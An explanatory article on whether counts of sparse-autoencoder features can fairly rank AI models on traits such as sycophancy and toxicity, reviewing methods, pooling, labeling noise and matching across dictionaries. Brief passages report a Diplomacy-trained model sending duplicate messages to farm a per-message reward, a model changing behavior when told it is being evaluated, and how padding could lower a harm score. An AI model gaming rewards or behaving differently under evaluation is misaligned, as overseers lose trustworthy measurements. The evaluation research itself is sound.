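# Can counts of interpretability features fairly compare the behavior of different AI models?

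## How features are counted and turned into a score

Interpretability research studies what happens inside AI models. One of its tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate detectors, each with a short label such as "mentions of dogs". A feature tally is a score based on how often chosen detectors respond. An evaluator picks detectors that seem related to a trait, such as flattery or toxicity, counts their responses, and compares the counts across models. Individual papers have used such counts, mostly to analyze text or select training data, but no established leaderboard ranks models by them. Whether such a ranking could be fair depends first on what is counted.

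### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, that list has 4,096 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret because most respond in several unrelated contexts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, started from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that a model can use more directions than an activation has entries by letting them overlap a little.

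A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Given an activation $x$, its encoder computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the result:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$, and $\sigma$ typically turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry $a_j$ is the value of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction. The full set of features is called the dictionary. It has many more features, often 65,536 or 131,072, than the activation has dimensions.

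Only a few features take a value above zero on any one token, because training makes activity expensive. Templeton and colleagues minimized the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j \lVert W_{dec,j}\rVert$$

where the left-hand term penalizes a poor copy and the right-hand term charges for every unit of feature activity. The constant $\lambda$ sets the price. Another approach imposes the limit directly. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, kept the 128 largest values on each token and set the rest of a 131,072-feature dictionary to zero. This has a consequence for counting: under such a rule the number of active features per token is nearly the same whatever the text is about, so a total over the whole dictionary tells an evaluator almost nothing. Any information lies in which features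 are active.

The largest of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One of them responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, others to brain science or to flaws in computer code. The dictionary was still incomplete. The three dictionaries reproduced at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained, and about 65 percent of the features in the largest one never became active over ten million tokens. Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), described the "ambitious dream" of enumerative safety, in which a complete list of a model's features would guarantee that the model will not deceive. Counts from a partial list cannot provide that guarantee, though they might still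 be useful for comparing models.

### Labels and the choice of features

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers show a language model texts on which the feature is active and ask what the texts have in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 70B forty excerpts per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked. They put the cost at $200 per million features. Using only the excerpts with the strongest activity led to narrow labels that missed weaker cases, while sampling evenly across all strengths sometimes led to labels too broad to be informative.

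A common way to check a label is to test whether a second model can use it to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. The resulting scores can depend heavily on which examples are drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the label. For one scoring method on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance in scores, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7 percent. Under three of the four scoring methods, the ten best-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. An evaluator who keeps only the features with high-scoring labels may therefore end up with a partly random set.

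Counting features also requires a rule for which ones to include. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried two rules, though they were choosing training prompts rather than ranking models. For the first, a language model read the labels of 129,130 features and marked 11,470 as related to safety. For the second, they ignored the labels and kept every feature that was active in a larger share of safety prompts than of general prompts. The second rule worked better for choosing training prompts, but it also kept features such as "References to health-related statistics and impacts", and they acknowledge that the group is impure.

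Labels can also mislead by linking a feature to a trait it may not indicate. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating training data, used GPT-4o-mini to judge which features were relevant to each of several traits. Human annotators confirmed 84 to 86 percent of the features they sampled for toxicity, helpfulness and instruction following. They did not check the features for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One feature that GPT-4o-mini accepted as a sign of sycophancy responds to "Sure, I'd" and "Of course! I'd", which are ordinary ways to begin a polite answer.

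### One reader model, or a dictionary for each model

An evaluator with a suitable group of features can compare several models by feeding all their responses to a single fixed model with a single dictionary, called the reader model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader for text from Grok-4 and nine other models. This method doesn't need access to the compared models' internals, so it works for commercial systems whose weights are secret. The results describe the text as the reader model represents it.

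The alternative is to count features of each model's own activations. Li, Wu and colleagues did this for toxicity and reported the largest number of active features in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the fewest in the category they rated explicitly toxic. This method could in principle detect something that never appears in the model's text. But it requires the weights of every model and a separate dictionary for each, and feature 42 in one dictionary has no particular connection to feature 42 in another. The evaluator must therefore make a new list of toxic features for each model, so a difference in the counts may come from the lists.

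### Three ways to count

A feature has a value on every token, while a tally usually needs one verdict per response. Turning many token values into one is called pooling, and the common choice is the maximum. For feature $j$ and response $r$, let

$$F_{jr} = 1 \text{ if } \max_t a_{jt} > \delta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of the response. A feature fires on a token when its value there exceeds the threshold $\delta$, and one such token is enough for it to count as firing in the whole response. Some researchers consider this too crude for safety. The method in *SAFER* (2025), a study of the reward models that score responses during training, adds up the values over all tokens, on the grounds that safety features "activate across context rather than at individual tokens".

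Researchers also choose the threshold. Yang and colleagues set theirs to 10 by hand. Li, Wu and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 on the same set of synthetic texts, and the share of target toxicity features that fired dropped from 81.8 percent to 45.8 percent and then 40.7 percent.

Now let $G$ be the chosen group of features and $N$ the number of responses from a model. Three tallies suggest themselves.

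The number of distinct features in the group that fire anywhere in the set of responses:

$$D = \sum_{j \in G} \max_r F_{jr}$$

The mean number of features that fire per response:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\sum_{j \in G} F_{jr}$$

The share of responses in which at least one feature fires:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \max_{j \in G} F_{jr}$$

The table below is an example with invented numbers. Two models answer the same five prompts, and the group contains five features, labeled "agreement", "praise", "apology", "deference" and "reversal". The upper rows list the features that fire in each response.

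| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | agreement, praise, apology, deference | agreement |
| Response 2 | none | agreement |
| Response 3 | agreement, reversal | agreement, praise |
| Response 4 | none | agreement |
| Response 5 | none | agreement |
| Distinct features, $D$ | 5 | 2 |
| Mean per response, $M$ | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Share of responses, $P$ | 40% | 100% |

Model A looks more sycophantic by number of distinct features, Model B looks more sycophantic by share of responses, and the two tie on the mean. All three results are arithmetically correct. Model A flatters rarely but in many ways at once, while Model B does one thing in every response, and the data don't determine which is worse. If the "agreement" feature resembles the one that responds to "Sure, I'd", Model B's 100 percent may reflect only politeness.

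Published papers use measures closely similar to all three. Li, Wu and colleagues count distinct features and divide by the number that fire in a reference set. Jiang and colleagues compute the share of documents in which each feature fires. Adding those shares over the group gives exactly $M$, so a feature that fires all the time can dominate the mean, but it counts only once in $D$.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of count matters little for certain purposes. When Li, Wu and colleagues replaced their distinct count with one that weights each feature by how often it fires, the toxicity detector they trained on the resulting data scored 61.74 instead of 62.60 on a 100-point scale. But that experiment only tested whether the two counts lead to equally useful training data. They can still rank models differently, as the toy table shows.

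Differences between models can also come from the number and length of their responses. $D$ can only rise as responses are added, so a model with 1,000 responses tends to have a higher $D$ than one with 500, whether that counts for or against it. Longer responses also give every feature more chances to fire. In a widely used set of instruction data, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and the number of features active in it. A model that writes longer responses could therefore top all three tallies for that reason alone. When selecting prompts, Li, Yu and colleagues corrected for length by dividing the number of newly covered features by the number of words. A 17-word request about corporate fraud then ranked 8th, and a rambling 212-word request ranked 18,773rd. If the same correction were used to compare models, a model could lower its score by padding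 a harmful answer with harmless text.

### From a count to a claim about behavior

Sycophancy, unlike the length of a response, cannot be observed directly. Social scientists call such a trait a construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes constructs as unobservable abstractions that are linked to data by a measurement model, which is a set of explicit statistical assumptions. Socioeconomic status is one of the paper's examples. An indicator is an observable quantity that serves as evidence of the construct, as income might for socioeconomic status. In a feature tally, each chosen feature is an indicator, and the trait named in the headline is the construct.

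Problems at this step are common in AI evaluation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Among those that defined what they were measuring, 47.8 percent relied on a contested definition, and the paper mentions harmlessness as an example. A feature dictionary does not settle such disputes, because someone still has to decide which labels count as harm.

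One school of thought in measurement theory, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies to machine learning, treats validity as a property of how people interpret a score and not of the score itself. On this view a single tally can support one statement and fail to support another. "Agreement features fired in more of Model B's responses" needs only a correct count. "Model B is more sycophantic" needs a good deal more:

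- The chosen features have to cover the construct and little besides. A list made from labels may contain polite openings, and a list made from frequencies may contain health statistics.
- Each feature has to fire when its concept is present and stay silent when it is not. Jiang and colleagues warn that features are imperfect in this respect, partly because of absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on cases that a more specific one covers.
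- The presence of a concept has to amount to the behavior. This seems to be the weakest link for many safety traits. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond both to code with security vulnerabilities and to abstract discussion of such vulnerabilities, so a model that writes unsafe code and a model that warns against it could receive the same count. They themselves caution that knowing about lies differs from actually lying.
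- All the features in the group have to point in the same direction. *SAFER* rates a feature's relevance by the size of the difference in its activity between preferred and rejected responses, whichever way the difference goes. A group selected on relevance alone can therefore mix signs of refusal with signs of harm, and a high total over such a group has no clear meaning.
- One more firing has to represent roughly the same amount of the trait, whichever feature it comes from. Mild flattery and a dangerous falsehood told to please the user each add one to the count. A concept that a larger dictionary splits into several narrow features may add several.
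- The models have to answer the same prompts under comparable conditions, and the same level of the trait has to produce the same expected score for each of them. Psychometricians call this last property measurement invariance. It can fail even when every feature has an accurate label, for instance if a feature learned flattery from one style of writing and misses it in another.

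## Comparing models by reading their text with one dictionary

Using a single reader model meets one of these conditions, because every response passes through the same detectors. Jiang and colleagues built their method around this property to find out how models differ without deciding in advance what to look for. They did not use it to rank models.

### From responses to a list of differences

Their dictionary came from Goodfire, an interpretability company that trained it on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations published in 2023. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, about 121 of the 65,536 features are active on an average token.

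Jiang and colleagues gave the same 1,000 chat prompts to ten models that were at or near the frontier in 2025, and Llama 3.3 70B read the responses. For each response they pooled every feature's values into a yes or a no, the $F_{jr}$ defined above. Averaging over the $N$ responses $R_m$ from model $m$ gives the feature's firing frequency:

$$f_{jm} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r \in R_m} F_{jr}$$

The main text describes this frequency as the share of documents with more than one active token, but an appendix describes it as the share with at least one. Anyone repeating the work has to settle which definition to use.

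To find what is distinctive about a target model $T$, they subtracted the highest frequency among its rivals:

$$g_j = f_{jT} - \max_{m \neq T} f_{jm}$$

This test is strict: it finds habits that belong to one model but misses those that two models share. Suppose a feature fires in 60 percent of the target's responses, 58 percent of one rival's and 5 percent of each other model's. The feature is excluded because the 2-point gap between the target and its closest rival is below the 3-point cutoff.

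The researchers kept up to 200 features with the largest gaps. To guard against bad labels, they had a language model write a new label for each feature, based on ten documents in which it fired and ten in which it did not. Gemini 2.5 Flash then condensed the results into at most ten hypotheses about the target, and was told to ignore any feature whose description did not fit the text. A judge model read every response from every model and decided whether it had the property described in each hypothesis. A hypothesis counted as valid if the resulting gap was larger than 1 percentage point.

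They also tested the features on data with known differences. One dataset contained a model's answers to the same questions in different tones, and another contained film descriptions labeled by genre. GPT-5 rated how closely the top five features matched the true difference, with 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The average was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. Some matches were indirect. For the "organized" tone, the model was told to write each answer as a list of frequently asked questions, and the top feature responds to transitions between questions and answers in educational text. That feature tracks the format in which the trait appeared, so it would probably not activate on a well-organized answer in ordinary paragraphs.

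### Ten models compared

Grok-4 from xAI, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google were each the target in a comparison with the other nine models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. The table lists some of the differences the judge confirmed.

| Target | Property of the response | Gap in points | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help, often in the last line | 46.3 | GPT-5 |
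| Grok-4 | Asks for more context | 45.6 | GPT-5 |
| Grok-4 | Adds a disclaimer about reliability or subjectivity | 20.4 | Qwen3-235B (thinking) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Presents information in a table | 38.1 | Qwen3-235B (thinking) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Contains corrupted characters | 35.4 | Qwen3-235B (thinking) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with "Of course!" or similar | 50.9 | Qwen3-235B |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agrees sarcastically or disingenuously | 1.2 | Grok-4 |

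Grok-4 also stood out, by about 20 points, for clarifying ambiguous questions. One riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket and worked through two possible readings.

The gaps in the table are differences between models in the share of responses where the judge found the property, not differences in how often features fired. The features helped identify what to look for, but the published numbers come from the judge.

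Even a confirmed difference needs interpretation. The corrupted characters in GPT-OSS-120B's responses may come from software that encoded the text before it reached the researchers, in which case they are little evidence about the model itself. The largest gap in the table is in polite openings, so a sycophancy count that included a feature like the "Sure, I'd" one could rank Gemini 2.5 Pro far above the other models just because it opens its responses politely.

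Test conditions also affect the results. Jiang and colleagues applied the same method to Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,000 programming problems, with and without an added instruction. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the share of responses that explicitly stated the problem's objective by 23.4 percentage points. Telling it that it was deployed in production raised the share with systematic step-by-step breakdowns by 18.2 points. Adding one sentence therefore changed the model's behavior by about as much as Grok-4 differed from its closest rival on disclaimers. A comparison between companies' models could easily pick up such differences unless the system prompts match.

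### Five generations of OpenAI models

The same researchers looked for trends across GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They kept only features whose frequency rose with every release, ranked them by total rise, and relabeled the top 50. The judge confirmed that newer models give more nuanced explanations with trade-offs, use more list-like layouts and write more hyphenated technical terms. Personalized offers of further help became common from GPT-4.1 onward.

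A feature's frequency can rise at every step by chance. Five frequencies can fall in 120 orders, so if the order were random, about 546 of the 65,536 features would rise throughout. Sorting by size removes most of the small chance rises, and the judge has to catch the others. In the relabeling, all the texts in which a feature fired came from GPT-5 and all the texts in which it did not came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a label could describe any difference between the two models, including one that has nothing to do with the feature.

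In a second analysis, the researchers paired features of the prompts with features of the responses and kept pairs whose association grew stronger over the generations. About 70 pairs remained, and they chose one largely because it interested them. It linked role-play prompts to a feature for poetic descriptions of nature. After relabeling, that feature appeared to detect objects and settings described as if they were alive. The researchers then generated 185 new role-play prompts and had a judge read the answers. Newer models personified objects more, and GPT-5 did so almost every time. This is probably the most convincing check in the paper, because the prompts were new. In the ten-model comparison, the judge read the same responses that had suggested the hypotheses, so it could confirm a difference that was peculiar to that sample.

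### A source of hypotheses or a final score

Generating hypotheses by counting features takes fewer tokens than having language models compare the responses directly. In the ten-model comparison, it took 3.5 million tokens, while two methods of direct comparison took 25.3 and 27.5 million. For comparisons between two sets of responses, it took closer to half as many tokens as direct comparison. Most of the difference arises because the reader model has to process each response only once, however many comparisons follow. The judge also confirmed the hypotheses from feature counts about as often as those from the language models, or more often.

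These token counts cover only the generation of hypotheses. Checking ten hypotheses against 1,000 responses from each of ten models takes 100,000 verdicts, so an evaluator who wanted to save money would have a strong incentive to drop the judge and rank models directly from the features. When features only suggest hypotheses, a false firing wastes one check and a feature that fails to fire leads to a missed discovery. In a ranking without a judge, the false firing would count toward a model's score, and the missed one would make the model look safer.

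To rank models by safety, someone would also have to choose the features before seeing the results, decide that more firing is worse, and set a rule for adding them up. Jiang and colleagues didn't have to make these decisions. A feature such as "clarifies ambiguities" has no agreed place on a scale from safe to dangerous. The prompts would have to change too, because ordinary chat requests give models few opportunities to do harm. The gap statistic $g_j$ wouldn't work either, because it compares one target with its closest rival and doesn't rank the other models. The researchers describe their work as a proof of concept and list the pooling rule and the metrics among the choices that others could improve.

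### The missing harmful features

Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features had labels, leaving 4,015 without one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire had removed "a significant portion of harmful features". That phrase comes from Goodfire's 2024 post *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, which is about an earlier dictionary for the smaller Llama-3-8B. For the 70B dictionary, *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3.5 percent of features were removed, including dead features, which never fire. That is roughly 2,300 features, so removal explains at most about 57 percent of the missing labels and leaves about 1,700 unexplained.

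Goodfire removed only a small part of the dictionary, but it said it targeted harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviors. McGrath and colleagues wrote that most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime. In the dictionary that Li, Yu and colleagues examined, a language model marked 8.9 percent of features as related to safety. If the same share applied here, the full dictionary would contain about 5,800 such features, and Goodfire could have removed up to two-fifths of them.

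The removal may have affected one result. Jiang and colleagues also used the dictionary to search documents for a requested property. They scored the searches by average precision, which is 1 when all the right documents come first and close to 0 when they are scattered through the list. For sexually explicit language in a general text collection, their method scored 0.06, while a standard text search helped by a language model scored 0.44. This was among the method's three largest losses on that collection. But the removal may not be the cause, because a feature labeled as detecting explicit erotic passages was still available.

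For a safety tally, the damage depends on which kinds of harm each model produces. Let $h_c$ be the share of a model's responses that contain harm of type $c$, and let $s_c$ be the probability that at least one remaining feature fires on such a response. If no response contains two types and there are no false alarms, the expected share of flagged responses is

$$P = \sum_c h_c\, s_c$$

The numbers in this illustration are invented. With the full dictionary, the features detect 90 percent of each type of harm, but after the removals they detect only 30 percent of graphic crime.

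| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with graphic crime | 25% | 5% |
| Responses with advice on fraud | 5% | 20% |
| Score with the full dictionary | 27% | 22.5% |
| Score after the removals | 12% | 19.5% |

Model A does more harm in total, yet it looks safer once the features are removed. This reversal happens even though both models are read with the same incomplete dictionary. A judge of the kind described above would not correct the error either, because it checks only the hypotheses that features suggest and so would miss a type of harm that has no detectors.

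An evaluator can partly fix this, because Goodfire released the dictionary's weights in January 2025 and others can now relabel its features. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, gives feature 38228 of this dictionary the label "provide harmful output", which a different language model wrote. The software package *interp_embed*, which implements the method, can also generate missing labels. Goodfire did not state whether the released file contains every removed feature, so an evaluator would still need to run known examples of each type of harm through the reader and check which features activate. Evaluators have to work from the weights anyway, since Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had deprecated its hosted service.

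### Following one model through training

A shared reader can also compare a model with its own earlier versions. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Google's Gemma 3 27B, with a dictionary of about 262,000 features, read 900 game transcripts from 25 training steps. The researchers kept only the features in Qwen's own output, excluding the instructions and game updates, because a change on the board could otherwise have been mistaken for a change in behavior.

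The model earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases. Late in training, a feature that responds to duplicate messages became more frequent, and sending duplicates is a plausible way to collect that reward. While investigating this, the researchers noticed that the model had also started to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. They counted both behaviors with features and with regular expressions, which are text patterns that a program can search for exactly. Both kinds of count rose late in training.

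This check has an advantage over a judge model because it doesn't depend on another language model's judgment. It works here because duplication is visible in the characters. Yan and colleagues did a similar check on a group of features about Napoleon and imperial titles, and found that the features' activity correlated strongly with the frequency of related keywords. Deception in a negotiation would be much harder to check this way, since a player can lie in ordinary words. Ranking models also requires closer agreement than a correlation shows. A feature count could correlate strongly with the text pattern and still be twice too high, which would matter if the error affected one model more than another.

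In a comparison between a training run that improved and one that stalled, a single feature served as an early warning. It was linked to the command that ends a phase of the game, and it began to differ between the runs at step 6, before their rewards diverged at step 9.

Single features described how the model changed less reliably than groups of similar features did. Yan and colleagues asked language models which of two excerpts came from later in training, with and without a hint based on the features. They report that 26 of 29 hints based on groups helped significantly, against 9 of 20 based on single features. Even that 9 is hard to reconcile with the single-feature examples they list, which all have p-values above 0.05. When 32 people tried the task, accuracy rose for 7 of the 12 group-based hints and fell for the other 5. A hint about foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points,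 partly because some of the excerpts contained no foreign language.

### What sharing the dictionary makes fair

When one reader model scores all the text, identical texts always receive identical scores. The reader applies the same list of harm features and the same thresholds to every model's text.

A shared detector doesn't even have to be accurate to put models in the right order. Let $\pi_m$ be the share of model $m$'s responses that have a trait. Let $s_{jm}$ be the probability that feature $j$ fires when the trait is present, and $q_{jm}$ the probability that it fires when the trait is absent. The expected firing frequency is

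$$E[f_{jm}] = \pi_m s_{jm} + (1-\pi_m)\, q_{jm}$$

If both probabilities are the same for models A and B, the subscript $m$ drops out of them and the expected difference becomes

$$E[f_{jA}] - E[f_{jB}] = (\pi_A - \pi_B)(s_j - q_j)$$

If a feature's error rates are the same for both models, the model with more of the trait has the higher expected frequency, provided the feature fires more often with the trait than without it. This is the best argument for a shared reader, but using one dictionary does not guarantee equal error rates, because the errors also depend on how each model writes. Suppose models A and B each flatter in 20 percent of their responses, and a feature fires on 80 percent of the flattering responses from each. If it also fires on 5 percent of A's other responses and 15 percent of B's, it fires on 20 percent of A's responses overall and 28 percent of B's, although the models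 flatter equally often.

Several details of the published setup could produce errors that differ between models. The dictionary's training data dates from 2023 or earlier, so it contains nothing written by Grok-4 or GPT-5, and labels can fail on unfamiliar text. The reader might also represent text from the related model Llama 4 Maverick more reliably than text from other models. Goodfire's interface could process at most 2,048 tokens, so Jiang and colleagues analyzed only texts below that length, which would most affect models that write long answers. The dictionary also may not be ideal for detection. McGrath and colleagues found that smaller, sparser dictionaries are better for steering a model's behavior, and they expect classification to benefit from larger ones.

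Differences in writing style, such as length, politeness and formatting, cannot distort a comparison in which neither model writes any of the text. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) gave two models the same existing text and recorded the probability that each assigned to every word. They combined these probabilities with a description of the word's context and trained a dictionary of 3,000 features on them, so that a feature could pick out contexts in which one model predicts better than the other. The method requires access to the models' probabilities, and it measures only how well they predict other people's words, so it could show that larger models are better at predicting archaic spellings but not whether they flatter their users more.

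## Comparing models by counting features inside each one

Counting features in each model's own activations could reveal things that a reader model misses, such as a danger in a request that shows up in the model's activations but not in its answer. But separately trained dictionaries are not directly comparable.

### No common numbering or unit

Training starts from random weights, so the order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares matching features across dictionaries to matching the corners of two triangles, one listed as B, C, A and the other as Z, X, Y. Nobody can tell whether the triangles have the same shape until they work out which corners correspond. Features are harder to match than corners because some have no counterpart in the other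 dictionary.

Feature values have no common unit either. If a feature's encoder weights and offset are doubled and its decoder column is halved, its value $a_j$ doubles on every token, but its contribution $W_{dec,j}\,a_j$ to the rebuilt activation stays the same. The penalty that Templeton and colleagues used doesn't change either, because it multiplies the value by the length of the decoder column. Training therefore doesn't favor one scale over another, and a firing threshold of 1 can be stricter in one dictionary than in another.

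A threshold of zero avoids this, but many dictionaries keep only a fixed number of values per token. Li, Wu and colleagues kept 20. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of dictionaries that Alibaba's Qwen team released for seven of its models, keeps 50 or 100. A feature then fires only if its value is among the largest for that token, so its count depends on the dictionary's other features.

Released dictionaries also treat their input differently. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude the tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text. OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 center and rescale every activation first, and Qwen-Scope leaves out unusually large activations without specifying the exact cutoff. An evaluator who followed each dictionary's instructions would count features over different tokens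 in different models.

### Matching features between dictionaries

One way to find counterparts is to check which features respond to the same words. Lan and colleagues ran the same web text through two models and computed the correlation between every feature $i$ in one dictionary and every feature $j$ in the other, over all tokens $t$:

$$\rho_{ij} = \mathrm{corr}_t\left(a^A_{it},\; a^B_{jt}\right)$$

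They paired each feature $i$ with the feature $j$ that had the highest correlation with it. Then they removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features shared a partner. Usually 10 to 30 percent of the pairs remained.

The researchers then compared how the features in the remaining matched pairs are arranged in each model. SVCCA finds weighted combinations of each model's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs, then averages the best correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does not reweight the coordinates, and checks whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, two sizes of a small open model from Google, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009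 for random pairings. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairings scored about 0.0004.

Features about the same topic were often arranged similarly across models too. For 24 features about emotions in two Pythia models, the SVCCA similarity score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. Features about countries in two generations of Gemma scored 0.39, which was not significantly higher than the score for shuffled pairs.

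Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that different models organize concepts in similar ways, and it seems to be good evidence. Comparing feature counts also requires each individual feature to be matched correctly between models. If one model's January feature were paired with the other's March feature, and vice versa, the similarity of the whole space would barely change, because both are calendar features, but a count of references to January would be wrong. The researchers' own results show that agreement between paired features and similarity of the whole space can differ. A set of pairs with a mean correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

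Even a perfect correlation between two features would not make their counts comparable, because doubling all of one feature's values changes how often it passes a fixed threshold but leaves the correlation unchanged. Correlations are also hard to measure for rare features. The Pythia comparison used 30,000 tokens of web text, and the Gemma comparisons used 22,500. A feature for advice on making weapons might never fire in a sample of that size, leaving no correlation to compute.

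Counting only features with a good match would discard most of both dictionaries, including any feature that only one model has. Those features might well account for a difference in safety. In the comparison of Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B, only 7 percent of the pairs remained, even though the models are closely related. The method also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, which rules out most comparisons between different companies' models.

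### Toxicity features in Mistral, Llama and Qwen2

Li, Wu and colleagues counted toxic features in each model without matching individual features across models. GPT-4o-mini graded whether each feature indicates toxicity, using "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". Mistral had more features than Qwen2 in all three positive grades, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came between them. The researchers interpret this order as a safety ranking. In their view, strong alignment training has suppressed toxic features in Qwen2, while weak alignment training has left many of them active in Mistral.

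They trained their own dictionaries, with 65,536 features, on about 711,000 queries from public instruction data. They took activations from halfway through each model, at layer 16 in Llama and Mistral and layer 14 in Qwen2. They do not state outright that each model got its own dictionary, but they imply it by using each of the three models as a separate source of features in their experiments.

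It is also unclear what they counted. The appendix text calls the features "activated", but the chart's caption calls them "missing". In the rest of the paper, a missing feature is one that fires somewhere in a large reference collection but nowhere in the researchers' starting data. If the caption is right, a high count means that the starting data did not activate many of that model's toxicity features. That would be a reason to collect more data, but it would be little evidence of how the model behaves.

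Either way, the models did not write the text. The toxicity task concerns user queries, and GPT-4o-mini was told to judge whether a feature could reveal a user's toxic intent. One feature responds to questions about whom to rob, and another to requests for help with cheating on a test. A model has to recognize such requests before it can refuse them, so a model that refuses them could easily have many such features.

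Two pieces of evidence suggest this. First, in the same paper, Qwen2 scored 51.44 out of 100 at detecting toxic queries before training on the synthetic data, Llama 38.97 and Mistral 27.66. Qwen2 had the fewest explicitly toxic features and Mistral the most, so the order by score is the reverse of the order by feature count. Perhaps Qwen2 represents toxicity with a few reliable features and Mistral with many unreliable ones. Second, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The features specific to the chat version included one that fires on requests for harmful instructions and another that fires on statements based on stereotypes. In that model, training to refuse seems to have gone together with more features for harmful requests.

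Some of the differences may arise because one dictionary splits a concept such as theft more finely than another. Grading errors matter too. When Li, Wu and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the relevance grades, the overlap between the new and old sets of missing features fell to 82 percent, and to 67 percent when they flipped 20 percent. The performance of the detector they trained on the resulting data fell much less, so their method can tolerate errors that a ranking by counts could not.

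The researchers have evidence that concepts carry over between the three models. Synthetic data built from Llama's features improved Qwen2's detection of toxic queries by 1.60 to 5.13 points more than data built from Qwen2's own features. But the experiment passes only text from one model to the other, so it shows that a description of a concept found in Llama can help train Qwen2. It doesn't provide a common scale for counting features.

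The appendix does not check the counts against a separate measurement of how safe the three models are. Even if it did, a match would be weak evidence, because a random ordering of three models is correct one time in six. A more informative test would compare several models before and after safety training, train more than one dictionary for each version, and check the counts against actual refusals. Until someone does that, the claim that fewer toxicity features mean stronger alignment is a guess, and the evidence from Gemma suggests the reverse may be true.

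### Counts that describe a benchmark

Qwen-Scope uses feature counts for a different purpose and checks them better. It aims to find out how many questions in a benchmark are superfluous without running many models on it. It passes each question through a single Qwen model and records which features are active on the last token. The footprint $F(B)$ of a benchmark $B$ is the set of all features that at least one of its questions activates. The footprint's size is the tally $D$ from above, taken over the whole dictionary and over questions instead of responses.

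If a small sample of questions already activates most of the footprint, the other questions probably test much the same things. Let $c_n$ be the average share of the footprint that a random sample of $n$ questions covers. For a benchmark with $N$ questions, the redundancy score is

$$\hat{R}(B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n \cdot \frac{N}{|F(B)|} = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n}{|F(B)|}$$

The average of $c_n$ is high when coverage rises quickly. The factor $N/|F(B)|$ lowers the score of a benchmark whose questions activate many different features. For example, if coverage grows linearly, a benchmark of 1,000 questions scores about 0.5 if it activates 1,000 features and about 0.25 if it activates 2,000.

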